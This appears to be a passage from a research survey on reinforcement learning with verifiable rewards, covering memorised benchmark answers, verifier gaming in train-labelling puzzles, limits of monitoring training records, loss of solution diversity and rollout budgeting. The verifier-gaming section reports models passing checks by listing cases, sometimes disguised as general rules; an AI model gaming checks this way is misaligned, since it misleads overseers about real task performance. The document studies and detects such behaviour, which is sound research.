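Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, another set of mathematics problems. Accuracy on stable questions barely changed. But keeping the trained weights in layers 18 to 22 and resetting everything else was not enough to produce the gain. Accuracy on MinervaMath was then 46%, slightly below the original model's. Yan and colleagues describe the shortcut as triggered in layers 18 to 20 but partly distributed across the network.

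In each layer, they then picked the ten neurons that were most active and most strongly promoted the words of the correct answer, and multiplied their activations by a constant. At layer 18, weakening these neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated sets by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. Neither change had a consistent effect on LiveMathBench. This comparison matters because scaling neurons that favour the correct answer might change accuracy whether or not the answer was memorised. In a supplementary test of every layer, accuracy also varied by more than 15 points at a layer well before the 18th, so the neuron experiments alone are weak evidence for the exact location.

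A more selective version intervened only when a classifier at layer 19 flagged a question as likely leaked. It acted on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got right only after training, and 19 of those 79 answers became wrong. This is good evidence that the model depended on the circuit for those 19 questions. The other 60 answers stayed correct, either because the intervention was too weak or because the model had another way of getting them. The classifier did not flag the remaining 49 questions, so they went untested. It also flagged none of the questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

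### What the circuit study leaves open

The main difficulty is defining a leaked question. A model can go from wrong to right because it retrieved a stored answer, but also because it learned to present answers properly, switched to a better method, or got lucky in sampling. In the reset experiments, the original model correctly answered 78% of the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions, although Yan and colleagues had selected them as questions it got wrong. It could therefore already answer many of them before training.

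Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question, it could complete only 0.4% of them. Yet resetting layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy more on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, so those layers may carry something besides memorised answers, such as a learned answer format. Memory and reasoning may also not use fully separate circuits, since the small networks that Du and colleagues studied used their arithmetic circuits to recall memorised sums.

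The pattern also seems specific to Qwen. It did not appear in Llama or OLMo, which is consistent with those models not having memorised the test questions. It did appear in a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, whose accuracy on 38 leaked questions fell from 39.5% to 2.6% after the same reset. Qwen3-8B showed only part of the pattern. It could complete leaked questions, and its later layers showed a similar peak, but its path patching results were closer to those for Llama and OLMo.

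The model memorised these answers in pretraining, so the study is evidence that training by reward can make a model rely more on answers it already had. It doesn't show that the model picked up a shortcut early in reinforcement learning and so missed a better method. The rewards were also deliberately uninformative. Wu and colleagues found that the model's MATH-500 answers were less similar to its original ones after training with correct rewards than with random rewards, which suggests that an accurate reward does more to change how the model solves problems.

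### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

A model can also learn a shortcut that involves no memorised answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles that describe the cars of several trains and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that it gives the right labels. A model can pass this check by listing which trains are eastbound instead of finding a rule.

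To detect this, Helff and colleagues check each output again on a copy of the puzzle that renames every train and car but keeps all their colours and other properties. A real rule still works because it refers only to properties, while a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The method needs no access to the model's weights or reasoning, so it also works on commercial models.

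Each model received 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The accuracy figures below count only answers that passed the check with new names.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Accuracy on the hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
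| OLMo3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

Some outputs were plain lists. Others had the form of a general rule but still named particular objects. Helff and colleagues find the second kind more worrying because it looks like a valid answer, and they suggest that training may have encouraged the models to conceal the shortcut. The outputs alone don't establish this, since a model might write a list in the form of a rule just because the task asks for a rule.

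Shortcuts were most common on hard puzzles, and in GPT-5 mini they increased with the amount of reasoning. The number of real solutions also increased, so the extra computation was not going only into shortcuts. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the overall trend with difficulty depends heavily on one model.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, because every model that produced them had that training, or presumably had it in the case of the GPT models, whose training details OpenAI has not published. But RLVR doesn't always produce shortcuts. OLMo3 had RLVR in both its 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions and produced none. OLMo3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13, so longer training against a verifier may encourage them.

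A controlled experiment gives much better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model on the puzzles for about 500 updates, one with rewards from the ordinary verifier and the other with rewards from the stricter verifier, which uses new names. Throughout training, they scored both copies out of 10 with each verifier. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until around update 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For the copy trained with the stricter verifier, the scores stayed together. The runs differed only in the choice of verifier, so that choice very probably caused the shortcut. It isn't clear how general the effect is, because the experiment included only one run of each kind and one type of puzzle.

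The timing does not fit early lock-in well. The model spent the first half of training improving at the real task and only then took up the shortcut, much as the policy in Geodesic's simulation learned the faithful solution before moving to the hack. Listing cases works on every puzzle, including those too hard for the model to solve, so it could earn more reward than honest attempts. The stricter score may have plateaued because the shortcut stopped the model from learning better rules, or because the remaining puzzles were too difficult for a model of this size.

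### Why training records cannot reveal accepted errors

In the first of these runs, a developer who saw only the ordinary reward would have seen steady progress. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this can happen. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). It falls, even though the reward is rising, whenever

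p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while hacks rise from 10% to 30% of accepted responses, correct responses fall from 45% to 42% of all responses.

Moya and colleagues also derive the condition under which the share of hacks grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions of change in the weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. With exact gradients, the share of hacks grows when

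(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the weight changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The second is never negative and grows with the share of hacks, so hacking can reinforce itself. In a bandit with one option of each kind, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. The share of hacks among accepted responses then grows only if it is already more than half, which agrees with the earlier result that the more likely of two equally rewarded options increases its lead. In a neural network, where responses share weights, the first term can be positive, and the share of hacks can then grow from a much lower level.

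The reward curve can't reveal this change, and Moya and colleagues prove that in their setting nothing else in the training record can either. Their record includes every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient. Suppose all accepted responses are correct in one case and some are wrong in another. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces the same record. Any alarm based on that record would go off equally often in both. Even a developer who knows that some accepted responses are wrong can't tell from the record which ones they are.

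By the same argument, no adjustment based on the record alone, including regularisation such as a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. Two definitions of correctness can fit the record equally well but differ on which accepted responses are hacks, so an update that suppresses hacks under one may suppress correct responses under the other.

These are worst-case results for a monitor that has no information about the task except the verifier's decisions. A person can tell that a list of train names isn't a rule, but only by knowing what the task requires. Helff and colleagues' second check applies the same kind of knowledge automatically. The proofs therefore mean that detecting shortcuts requires information from outside the verifier, not that it is impossible.

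Moya and colleagues propose to get this information by *auditing*, which means checking whether particular accepted responses are correct. They use the results to add a correction to each update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for hacks, it makes hacks less likely and correct responses more likely. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this even though they audited only some responses.

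An audit of the final answer would still miss memorisation, because a recited answer can be correct. To catch it, the auditor would have to change the numbers in the question, as Helff and colleagues changed the names of the trains.

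## What a trained model can no longer find

The hypothesis's fourth claim is that training leaves better solutions unsampled. If a trained model never produces a particular solution, the base model may not have been able to produce it either, training may have destroyed a skill the solution needs, or the model may still have the skill but no longer begin solutions that way. To distinguish these cases, researchers compare what the base and trained models find in many attempts, and can then give the trained model the beginning of a missing solution to see whether it finishes it.

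### The pass@k crossover

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva mathematics problems before RLVR than after it.

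They also followed one run over time, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on those and 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
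| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On new problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. On MATH500, the trained model still beat the base model at pass@256 after 150 steps, with 97.2% against 96.2%, but fell behind by step 300. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on when training stops. The loss also doesn't always occur. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three of them scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on the new problems.

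The trained models solved few problems that their base models couldn't. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. In a block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and the base model 23, and the base model had missed only one of those 20. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model reach its existing solutions more reliably without adding new ones. Counting solved problems can't fully establish this, since a model might learn a new method for a problem it could already solve. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

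Lower entropy explains part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's *temperature*, which makes sampling more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the written reasoning and the answer are correct. The paper argues that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning and that ordinary pass@k does not measure this.

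The objection is serious for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 samples per problem, and random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in that many attempts about 64% of the time.

The researchers had anticipated the problem and read the working behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without working. Of the hardest questions that remained, the base model had sound working for five out of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six.

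The crossover also appeared in programming, where a solution has to pass every test and a lucky guess is very unlikely, so guessing can't explain the whole effect. It may still exaggerate the gap on hard mathematics problems, where the hand-checked sample was tiny.

### Solutions the base model did not find

Other studies report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the original model doesn't solve even with repeated sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming problems grouped into families. In some families, the original model failed on every one of many attempts. During reinforcement learning, reward stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%.

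This is strong evidence that RLVR isn't always limited to selecting among solutions the base model readily samples. It doesn't show that the solutions learned in training had zero probability at first. Learning could start only if the model found a rare success or the reward gave partial credit.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the crossover depends on what happens before reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. At the checkpoint after only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. But when they first trained a checkpoint to imitate worked solutions (*supervised fine-tuning*), GRPO raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Their explanation is that the model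 had already seen solutions to the same questions, so GRPO only refined what it had learned.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that narrowing occurs only when reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning. This is too strong, because Yue and colleagues trained their mathematics models directly from base models and still found a crossover. The two results may be compatible if Qwen2.5 saw many worked solutions in pretraining, as evidence of leaked benchmarks suggests. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while some crossovers appear only after hundreds. With some random seeds, training on the earliest checkpoints did not improve the model, and the reported gains exclude those runs.

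Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased its benefit much more than enlarging the model from 1 to 4 billion parameters did. Missing knowledge seems to have limited the results on these problems. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar limit in chess. When models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, their accuracy stopped improving at a certain level. Training them beforehand on 1,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning didn't raise that level, and the researchers suspected that the models had too little knowledge of chess.

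Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, taught small models chess by training them on millions to billions of tokens of human games. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on generated lines of play and trained them on puzzles with GRPO. Because a position has a limited number of legal moves, the researchers could estimate how likely a model was to play each one before and after reward training.

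On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Pass@1 rose with training, while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

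These correct moves were rare at first, but ordinary sampling could still produce them. A move with 4% probability appears at least once in eight samples about 28% of the time. Shen and colleagues therefore show that reward can make uncommon solutions more likely, which is a weaker result than showing that it can find solutions the model never produced. Their results also explain how pass@k can stay flat while the model changes a good deal, since gains on some puzzles offset losses on others.

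### Following every solution in Countdown

In ordinary mathematics, nobody can list every valid solution, so a missing one is hard to notice. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used Countdown, a number game whose solutions can all be listed. The model has to reach a target using each of three or four given numbers exactly once. For example, it can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program listed all the valid expressions, counting trivial reorderings as the same. The researchers then measured *solution coverage*, the share of all valid solutions that the model produced in 320 samples.

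They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it on 150 new problems. They also tested a published series of GRPO checkpoints on 135 problems.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
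| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Coverage more than tripled, then fell by two thirds from its peak. Much of the early rise probably came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose more than fivefold. (The paper's text gives the rise as fiftyfold, which fits the interval from step 25.) From step 150 on, pass@1 and coverage both fell, so the later loss of coverage didn't improve accuracy.

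Even at step 275, the model had higher coverage and pass@256 than the base model, the opposite of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. Comparing only the first and last models can therefore miss a large loss. In this run, the policy had found many solutions by step 50 and then stopped producing them.

The loss extended beyond difficult problems. On 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, average coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. Only 31% of the solutions found at step 50 appeared again at step 275. The model solved another 33 problems at step 50 but none of them at step 275, even with 2,048 samples per problem.

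### Unable to start, or unable to finish

Zhou and Li divided each solution into an opening, consisting of the first number and operation, and everything after it. "4 ×" is one opening for the example above, and both solutions given there use it. The chance of solving a problem by a particular opening is then

P(solve by this opening) = P(choose the opening) × P(finish, given the opening)

To find out which factor had fallen, they first measured the probabilities that the model gave to 1,530 valid solutions at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the log-probability of tokens before the first operation fell by an average of 4.50, which made a typical one about 90 times less likely. For tokens in the rest of the solution, the average fall was 0.28, or about 1.3 times less likely. The GRPO checkpoints showed the same imbalance.

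The researchers then started the model's answer with the chosen opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, this raised how often the model completed a solution with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. Supplying the whole first calculation raised the rate only a little further, to 27.6%. In the GRPO series, the opening alone raised the rate from 10.4% to 18.8%.

Supplying the opening of a solution automatically raises the completion rate somewhat, because the researchers have already made the first choice for the model. Comparing checkpoints that were both given openings avoids this problem. The step-50 model finished 11.3% of the time and the step-275 model 21.2%, so the later model was better at finishing these solutions even though it was much less likely to start them.

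The model could still finish from an opening even after it had stopped using that opening itself. The researchers identified 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the step-50 model finished 47.5% of the time and the step-275 model finished 52.9% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

They also tested the later model on the 33 problems it had stopped solving. When they inserted a workable opening into its failed attempts, 17.6% of the continuations reached a valid solution using that opening, compared with 4.4% when they enumerated the possible continuations. When they inserted no arithmetic, none of the continuations used the chosen opening, but 11.7% still reached some valid solution. The model could evidently solve some of these problems if it kept going after a failure.

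This is the clearest evidence so far for the hypothesis's fourth claim, but the trained model mostly lost alternatives that were equally good. All valid Countdown solutions earn the same reward, and no opening represents a more general method than another. The bandit model predicts this kind of loss when one of several equally rewarded options starts ahead. The exception is the 33 lost problems, where the trained model lost every solution it had.

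### Recovering the missing solutions

If the model only needs help with the opening, it should be possible to recover solutions without retraining. Zhou and Li tested several ways to do this on 100 problems, with 64 samples for each.

| Change to the step-275 model | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt asks for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Researchers force a different first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
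| Step-50 logits mixed in for the final answer only | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Higher temperature | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Step-50 logits mixed in during the reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Step-50 weights blended into layers 20–28 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half of the samples taken from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Asking the model for another method barely helped. Forcing a different operator without choosing the number before it didn't help either. Blending in the earlier model's weights raised coverage by a relative 37% with no loss of accuracy, though the apparent gain in pass@1 could be chance. Taking half of the samples from the earlier model nearly doubled coverage, but pass@1 fell sharply because the earlier model is usually wrong.

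In another approach, which needs no old checkpoint, the researchers divided the samples evenly among all the openings that could lead to a solution. This increased coverage by 7.7 percentage points over ordinary resampling. It gave no significant benefit at step 50, when the model still varied its openings by itself. Because the approach requires a program that can already identify which openings work, it is more useful as evidence that the solutions are recoverable than as a practical way to recover them.

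### Problems that the base model rarely solves

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (not the Zhou of the Countdown study) reports that how likely a model is to lose the ability to solve a problem depends on how often the base model solves it.

| Class of problem | Base model's success rate |
|---|---|
| Solved easily | Above 60% per attempt |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% per attempt |
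| Boundary | Below 10% per attempt, but above 40% in 256 attempts |
| Out of reach | At most 40% in 256 attempts |

A boundary problem has a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%. The model will often solve it given many attempts, but a group of eight rollouts will often contain no success to reinforce.

Zhou models the danger by assuming that training eventually settles completely on either a correct or an incorrect approach. If the correct approach starts with probability w, settling on it raises pass@k by (1 − w)ᵏ, and settling on the wrong one lowers it by 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ. With w at 2% and 256 attempts, the possible gain is 0.6 percentage points and the possible loss is 99.4. Real training need not settle completely, but the model explains why pass@k can fall so far on these problems.

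The proposed remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, takes eight samples from the base model for each problem. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, the trainer gives no reward for that problem and applies only a KL penalty relative to the base model. The trainer repeats this check every 100 steps. The check is crude because a problem the base model solves 5% of the time has only about a one-in-three chance of passing.

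Zhou reports three runs of each method on Qwen2.5-7B. On the new competition problems, ordinary GRPO averaged 25.1% at pass@1 and 68.3% at pass@256, while anchoring averaged 29.0% and 73.0%. On boundary problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points with GRPO and rose by about 2 with anchoring.

Simpler measures, each tested in a single run, gave part of the benefit. Leaving the protected problems out of training reduced the boundary loss to 12 points. Stopping training at step 300 reduced it to 16 points and gave the same pass@1 as the full GRPO run. Protecting a random 70% of problems left a loss of 24 points and lowered pass@1, so which problems are protected seems to matter.

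These results need independent confirmation because they come from a single-author workshop paper about one family of models, and some of the numbers are puzzling. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on two benchmarks, at both pass@1 and pass@256, although Zhou describes separate runs of 1,000 updates. Zhou also reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems but only 201 problems across all classes, which can't both be true of the same set. Zhou explains neither the matching scores nor this discrepancy. The classification is still useful because other researchers can apply it to any model before training.

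### Which losses are reversible, and which are harmless

A lost solution is easiest to recover when the model can still carry it out and someone has a saved checkpoint or knows how the solution begins. Most of the solutions lost in Countdown were of this kind. Zhou's anchor has to act before a solution is lost, because it measures drift on the policy's own samples and can't restore an approach that the policy has stopped sampling.

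A Countdown solution needs only 6 to 10 more tokens after its opening, so solutions to longer problems may be harder to recover. Zhou and Li tested this on ordinary mathematics by giving a trained model first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had not. The trained model then reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. It could therefore still complete many of the approaches it had abandoned, although Zhou and Li found that it did so less reliably as the remaining solution grew longer.

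Losing an approach does little harm to a user who wants only the answer, as long as another approach solves the same problem. In one GSM8K question, a baker plans to make twice as many cookies as last year, makes 15 more than planned, drops 5, and ends up with 110. The base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained version could also solve the problem, but it usually wrote an equation and never worked backwards in 64 attempts.

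The same was true on average for that pair of models across six mathematics benchmarks. Training raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0% and left pass@64 almost unchanged (75.4% before, 76.0% after), while the share of distinct sequences of calculations fell from 78% to 44%. The model's solutions became less varied, but it could still solve about as many problems in 64 attempts. The lost variety would matter more to someone who wanted several independent solutions, or who planned to train the model further on problems where the abandoned approach worked better.

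A model can also become more accurate without narrowing the range of solutions it finds. The OLMo-3 models with 7 billion parameters went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between answers, then RLVR. Between the first and last stages, pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%, while the share of distinct calculation sequences barely changed. In Countdown, Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on several solutions to each training problem. It reached 33.3% pass@1 and 70.9% coverage, while the late GRPO checkpoint reached 42.9% pass@1 and 26.8% coverage. Supplying eight solutions per problem instead of one raised coverage from 47.1% to 76.6%. These comparisons involve different data and training methods, so they don't isolate what preserved the variety. Fine-tuning on several solutions also requires having them in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning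 the model has to find them itself.

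## How to spend compute on exploration

A trainer without a supply of known solutions has to find them by sampling, and every sample costs compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the sampling cost of a training run as

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of prompts in each update, n is the number of rollouts per prompt, M is the number of updates, and C is the total number of rollouts. For a fixed C, larger groups leave room for fewer prompts or fewer updates. The table shows three ways to spend 1,048,576 rollouts with 128 prompts in each update. The last two columns give the chance that one group contains a particular solution at least once.

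| Rollouts per prompt | Updates | Solution with probability 0.01 | Solution with probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,024 | 8% | 0.0008% |
| 64 | 128 | 47% | 0.006% |
| 512 | 16 | 99% | 0.05% |

If the policy never changed, all three plans would be equally likely to find the 1% solution, because they use the same number of rollouts. But the policy changes with every update, and a larger group does more of the sampling before a shortcut can take over. In the earlier bandit example, a shortcut took over in little more than 20 updates, or about 170 rollouts in groups of eight. With a group of 512, the policy attempts the prompt 512 times before the first update, while it still produces the better solution at its original rate.

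This doesn't help when a solution has a one-in-a-million probability, because an even chance of sampling it requires about 693,000 rollouts on that one prompt. A lone success also counts for less in a larger group. In GRPO, the multiplier on the update is σ, which is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.04 for one in 512. For solutions this rare, something else has to raise the probability first, such as progress on related prompts or outside help.

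### Training for longer

The simplest way to get more samples is to increase M. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes a long training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

The run used a small KL penalty on the policy's distance from a reference model. As the policy moved further away during training, the penalty increasingly dominated the loss, until updates achieved little. NVIDIA therefore replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients. Unlike the resets that cured the primacy bias in small agents, this kept all the policy's weights.

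The team performed several resets, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. One reset restored programming performance after a sharp decline. Over the whole run, average single-answer accuracy improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. It is hard to tell how much the resets contributed, because the team also changed the data, the reward, the group size and the length limit between stages. A drawback of resetting is that the current policy, which may be narrower, becomes the new standard.

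Longer training eventually stops improving results. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a model already trained for 3,000 steps with ProRL, a prolonged training approach. Over another 535 steps with the same recipe of 16 rollouts per prompt, the mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.08, then slipped to 62.02.

### Hundreds of rollouts per prompt

Liu and colleagues also trained from the same starting point with 512 rollouts per prompt. They based this choice on an analysis of how a single update affects a single choice of token. The update raises the probabilities of correct sampled tokens and lowers those of wrong ones. The probabilities of unsampled tokens also change, because all the probabilities must add up to one. If the sampled tokens earned a positive reward overall, the update can make correct but unsampled tokens less likely.

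For a token with probability p and a group of N rollouts, the expected size of this side effect is proportional to p²(1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 0.01, the factor (1 − p)ᴺ is 0.85 for 16 rollouts and 0.006 for 512, so larger groups nearly eliminate the effect. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, no correct token lost probability when the groups were largest.

However, the theorem behind this concerns the total probability of correct tokens, not the probability of each one. An infinitely large group would give exact gradients, and in the bandit model even exact gradients favour the likelier of two equally good options. Large groups therefore remove the losses from unlucky sampling, but an option that starts out likelier keeps its advantage.

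The results on the language model were as follows. (Reasoning Gym is a collection of automatically generated puzzles.)

| Rollouts per prompt | Extra rollouts | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
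| 512 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

At roughly equal numbers of rollouts, the large groups scored 0.6 points higher in both mathematics and programming and 1.3 points higher on Reasoning Gym. The next nine million rollouts added another 0.4 points in mathematics. The longest run used about 11,000 GPU-hours on 64 GPUs to gain 1.3 points in mathematics.

Some of the time saved came from using the hardware more efficiently, not from exploration. Generating many answers to one prompt raised throughput from 36.5 to 72.4 samples per second. Silent groups also became less common, so the trainer could use 62% of the samples instead of 41%.

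After equal training time, the large groups raised single-answer accuracy by 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 problem results. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the test measures variation between problems, not between repeated training runs. On a few benchmarks neither group size helped consistently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may be too few for the harder problems. They tried only two group sizes on real models, so their results don't show where larger groups stop being worthwhile.

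### Moving rollouts between prompts

Giving every prompt 512 rollouts wastes most of them on prompts that need only a few. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, kept the total fixed and divided it unevenly. Their starting point is the problem of silent groups. For a success rate p, the average number of rollouts needed to get both a success and a failure is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

This is 3 when p is 0.5 and about 100 when p is 0.01. At p = 0.01, it takes 229 rollouts to have a 90% chance of getting both.

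They then define the value of giving N rollouts to a prompt as

value = [1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ] × p(1 − p)²

The first factor is the chance of getting a signal. The second approximates how much one update would raise the success rate, and it peaks at p = 1/3. Choosing N for every prompt to maximise the total is a version of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. A standard algorithm solves it in a second or two.

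Suppose two prompts share 16 rollouts, and the model solves one 95% of the time and the other 5%. An even split has a total value of 0.0160. Giving the easy prompt two rollouts and the hard one 14 raises the total to 0.0233, an increase of nearly 50%. The method estimates each prompt's success rate, p, from the previous pass through the data. Prompts that the model has never solved have a value of zero under the formula, so they receive whatever rollouts are left over.

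Li and colleagues tested this on four models with an average of eight rollouts per prompt and as many as 93 for some prompts. Average scores across their benchmarks were 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than with GRPO at the same budget. They estimate that GRPO would need about twice the compute to match the method. Reallocation helped more when samples were scarcer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain was 5.7 points at four rollouts per prompt (39.8 to 45.5) and 2.3 points at eight.

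Reallocation made less difference to the hardest prompts. After 1,000 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed every time on 3,596 of 17,917 prompts with reallocation and 3,793 without it. For 577 of those 3,596 prompts, the policy had produced at least one correct rollout at some point in training but failed to retain the solution, so more sampling addresses only part of the problem. Li and colleagues suggest storing rare successes and training on them again.

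Estimates from the previous pass can be out of date. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) instead samples a few pilot rollouts from the current policy, estimates each prompt's success rate, and uses the remaining budget on prompts within a chosen range. The range keeps hard prompts that the model occasionally solves and drops those it has nearly mastered. But a few rollouts may not distinguish a prompt the model rarely solves from one it never solves. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, four pilot rollouts would all fail 96% of the time, and a range that excludes zero would then discard the prompt.

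*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) spreads one rollout budget over the whole training run, so rollouts can also be shifted between passes through the data. Its theoretical model gives each prompt a fixed score for how much the policy can learn from it. This is a strong simplification because a prompt from which the policy learns nothing early on may become useful once the policy has improved on other prompts.

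### How to split the whole budget

Cheng and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 8 to 2,048 rollouts per prompt on an easy set of mathematics problems, which the base model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, and a hard set, which it solved in at most 6%.

The best group size grew with the compute budget and then levelled off. Runs with small groups improved quickly but plateaued early, while runs with larger groups started slowly but reached higher performance. On the easy set, groups of 512 rollouts worked best at the highest budgets, and groups of 2,048 did no better. With a training set of only 500 problems, the best size levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

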